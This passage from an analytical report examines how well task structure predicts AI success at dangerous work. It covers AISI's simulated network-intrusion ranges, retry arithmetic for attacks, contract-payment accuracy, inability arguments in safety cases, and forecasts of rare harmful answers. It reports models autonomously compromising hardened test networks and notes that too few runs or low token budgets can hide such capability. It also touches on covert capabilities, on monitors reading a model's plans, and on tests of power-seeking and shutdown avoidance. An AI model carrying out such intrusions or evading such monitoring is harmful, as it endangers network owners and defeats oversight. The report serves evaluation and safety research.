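Wrong predictions do the most harm on tasks such as breaking into a computer network or applying a contract to thousands of payments. Network intrusion is the best-documented dangerous case, because evaluators have published how many steps their simulated attacks involve and how often successive models completed them.

### Step counts on simulated networks

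The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Its designers built in a 32-step attack route, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours to complete. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

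Cooling Tower is a shorter attack than The Last Ones, but it was harder to complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

A forecast based on step count would have been the opposite. If every step has the same chance of success, completing the 32 steps of The Last Ones 60% of the time implies a 98.4% success rate per step, and so 89% over the seven steps of Cooling Tower. The 60% is a rough estimate from ten attempts, but even the bottom of its 95% interval, 26%, would imply 75% on Cooling Tower. As with the puzzles, a step in one task can involve far more work than a step in another.

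The point where a run stops also depends on the token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expects models would get further with more. It plots the average number of steps completed at each budget, but an average of 16 could mean that every run gets stuck at the same hard step, or that runs fail at many different steps, as they would with a constant error rate. A forecaster would need each run's stopping point to distinguish the two.

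The kind of steps in an attack seems to matter more than the number. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on separate short challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. In evasion, it was 52%, barely up from 51%. One step with a 52% success rate lowers the chance of completing an attack about as much as 13 steps at 95% do, so a forecaster should count evasion steps separately.

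Good results on separate challenges may overstate how well a model can carry out a sequence of them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle individual tasks well but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching operation or repair their own errors. The benchmark represents each attack as a tree showing which steps depend on others. Such a tree could provide a measure of compositional depth, but the published description does not relate depth to success.

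### A network without a planted route

A third range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route, so nobody could have counted the steps beforehand. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

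The sharp difference between generations fits the way failures compound over a long chain of steps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on separate network challenges. At that success rate per step, it would finish a 30-step chain 16% of the time, while a model that never fails a step would always finish. This is only suggestive, since Irregular's challenges are not the steps of Zero Energy.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first taking over the machines outside them, so a structural measure calculated from the designers' plan would have included work the models could skip. Real networks contain many accidental weaknesses, so a plan would be an even poorer guide to the shortest route there.

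The result does not show that the models could do the same to a defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, turned off a Windows security feature and used software without the latest patches. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts.

### Retries and checks

Suppose an attack has 30 steps, a model succeeds at each with probability 95%, and one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. If the model instead gets up to three independent tries at each step, with a perfect checker to detect failures, a step fails only when all three tries fail. That has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so the chance of finishing rises to 99.6%. Restarting the whole attack is much less effective, because three complete runs have only a 52% chance of at least one success.

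The 99.6% assumes that each retry succeeds or fails independently of earlier attempts. If the model could never do 5% of the steps and always did the rest, retries would change nothing and the figure would stay at 21%. If only 1% of steps were impossible and the other failures were due to chance, the model would finish 74% of the time. Real failures lie somewhere between these cases. In the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, repeated runs of a task mostly had the same result, so independence is a poor default assumption.

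One attempt can also make later attempts easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had left behind on a system. The second model had a shorter task than the first, although the target was the same.

The checker's accuracy matters as much as the independence of the tries. If the checker accepts 20% of failed tries as successes, and each undetected failure ruins the attack, the chance of finishing with three tries per step falls to 73%. Intruders often get reliable checks without extra work, because they can see whether a stolen password opens an account. But their failed tries may alert a defender. If each failed try has a 20% chance of ending the attack, the chance of finishing is again 73%. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering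 alerts, so retries are less risky there than they would be in a well-defended network.

### One success or no failures

An attacker can often try many times, needs only one success and can use any route that works. A system that pays medical claims has one correct answer per claim and must find it nearly every time. The table shows how the same success rate affects each case, assuming 20 independent attempts.

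| Success rate per attempt | At least one success | All 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 64% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 0.0001% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 36% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

If a structural measure correctly predicts that a model will succeed 50% of the time, the model is dangerous at an intrusion task but useless for unsupervised payments. Cooling Tower is a real example. Even at a 30% success rate, nine independent attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

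The two uses therefore need forecasts of different points on the same curve. Misuse forecasts need the task length at which success becomes negligible, perhaps 1%, while forecasts for critical work need the length at which success first drops below, say, 99.9%. With a constant error rate per step, the first length is about 4,600 times the second. Unless the error rate really is constant, a forecast of one length is little help in predicting the other. At a true capability cliff, the two lengths are close together, so a single forecast can serve both uses.

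Some misuse also requires reliability. An intruder facing alert defenders may get only one try, and someone who cannot tell whether a step worked gains nothing from repeating it. Conversely, some critical work has an excellent checker, as mathematics does in the proof assistant Lean.

### Contracts with one branch and with 76

In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) tested models on a task where nearly every answer must be right. They generated 100 events for each of four real commercial contracts, such as a shipment with a given weight and date. The models had to work out what the contract required for each event, such as the price. Ordinary code produced the correct answers, based on lawyers' and other experts' interpretation of the contracts.

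The alternative was a rule-based system. A language model translates the contract into formal rules once, experts review the translation, and a program then applies the rules. A small language model only chooses which rules to run and reports the result.

| Contract | Branches | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
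| Energy supply | 1 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| City services | 3 | 36% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Health coverage | 5 | 74% | 91% | 73% | 69% | 100% |
| Transport | 76 | 22% | 46% | 45% | 30% | 98% |

The branches that Sójka and Kowalczyk call "states" are decision paths and price brackets in the contract, and counting them does not measure state size. Choosing one of 76 branches takes 6.2 bits, less than specifying the order of five objects takes, so neither the size of the choice nor the memory it requires explains the low scores.

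The number of branches correctly ranks the four contracts by difficulty for Claude and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but not for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which did far worse with three branches than with five. No contract tested had between five and 76 branches, so the results cannot show where accuracy falls or whether it falls abruptly. The contracts also differ in the kind of logic they use.

A language model classified 71% of the mistakes as using the wrong variable or condition, such as applying one weight class's rate to a shipment in another. Almost none were arithmetic errors. Sójka and Kowalczyk infer that reasoning helps with depth, as in the city contract's chain of date lookups, but not with breadth, as in the transport contract's many branches. Two contracts are weak evidence for a general rule, but the distinction would be easy to test by varying depth and breadth separately.

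The comparison favours the rule-based system, which the authors' company built and uses for its customers. Experts had checked its rules, whereas the models had to interpret the whole contract again for every event and had no rule engine to call. The models are also about a year old. A fairer comparison would give current models a code interpreter and let them write and test the rules themselves.

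The rule-based system made two errors in 400 events, both because the small language model chose the wrong rule or left out a fact. Lee calculates that 400 events are too few to support a claim of 99% reliability if even one contains an error. The system's errors may also be far from independent in use. If the original translation misreads a clause, every later payment under that clause will be wrong until someone notices.

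### Arguments that a model cannot do harm

Some safety arguments rely on a model being unable to carry out a harmful task. The developer then does not have to prove that the model would refuse or that safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this reasoning for harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

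Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

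A conclusion that relies on a missing capability no longer holds once a model gains that capability, so the developer needs to know how close that is. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR considered a different risk, that of AI speeding up AI research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

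Structural measures could in principle strengthen an inability argument. If a plan required more serial computation than a model's opaque serial depth allows, the model would have to write part of the plan down, and a monitor might read it. But nobody can yet prove that a practical plan exceeds this depth, and a harmful action may need very little computation.

Tests give better evidence, but they can also lead people to conclude wrongly that a model cannot do something. In September 2026, Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy, a hardened network, in every completed run. Both findings can be correct because the targets were different, but the second shows that the first did not describe a general limit of the model.

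A low token limit has a similar effect. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. A new version of the same model can also overturn a result, as happened with Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower.

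Testing a model only a few times can also miss a dangerous capability. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A developer who wrongly concludes that a model cannot do something dangerous may release it without the safeguards it needs. The opposite mistake delays a release or blocks legitimate users, but is usually easier to reverse. For misuse, a forecaster should therefore demand much stronger evidence that a model cannot do a task than that it can. For safety-critical work, the forecaster should instead demand stronger evidence that the model can do the job reliably.

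### Extrapolating from rare answers

Developers can also forecast rare successes statistically, without analysing the task. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how to predict whether a model that behaves safely in a small test will give at least one harmful answer across many more requests.

A refusal does not reveal whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in a hundred or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate this chance, p, for each request and extrapolate the trend from the requests where p is highest. They assume that −log p for these requests shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

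For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of requests in a test of 1,000 all have p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps give 2.67 and then 1.78, so the riskiest request among 100,000 should have a p of about 1.7%. (In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values.)

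The method was tested on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

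The overall risk can be high even if the risk from each request is low. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

This method addresses the question that matters for misuse, and its forecasts have been checked against observed results, which nobody has done for a structural measure on dangerous tasks. But it extrapolates only the number of requests, so it can't predict success on a longer or harder task. It also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, but real attackers adapt. Finally, it needs a finished model, whereas a structural measure could in principle give a warning before training ends.

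Measuring rare successes by repeating full runs would be expensive for long agent tasks. If the true success rate were 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success would take about 3,000 runs, or roughly $500,000 at $168 a run. An evaluator could instead start runs partway through an attack, measure each stage separately and multiply the success rates. Four stages with a 10% success rate each would imply an overall rate of 1 in 10,000, and a few dozen runs per stage would be enough for a rough estimate. This would use the task's structure to make rare successes measurable, but it would miss the failures in sequencing and recovery that Irregular described.

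### What developers' frameworks measure

AI companies' safety frameworks define danger by what a model achieves. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates cybersecurity risk as High or Critical, and that after tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model is rated Critical if it can independently develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out a full attack on a tough target when given a high-level goal.

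The definition doesn't specify a number of steps, memory requirement or depth, so a model that finds a shortcut still counts as dangerous. But evaluators can apply the definition only once there is a model to test, and the answer depends on their targets, budgets and scaffolds.

The tests are not standardised either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify. A registered structural forecast would at least be such a claim.

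No company framework or regulator appears to use output entropy, state size, compositional depth or circuit complexity to decide whether a model is safe. AISI comes closest. It publishes step counts and estimates of expert time, but uses them to describe its tests and track progress, and it calls human time an inexact predictor of AI performance. Redwood Research has proposed reporting opaque serial depth alongside direct tests, which would add a measure of the model's structure but not of the dangerous task's.
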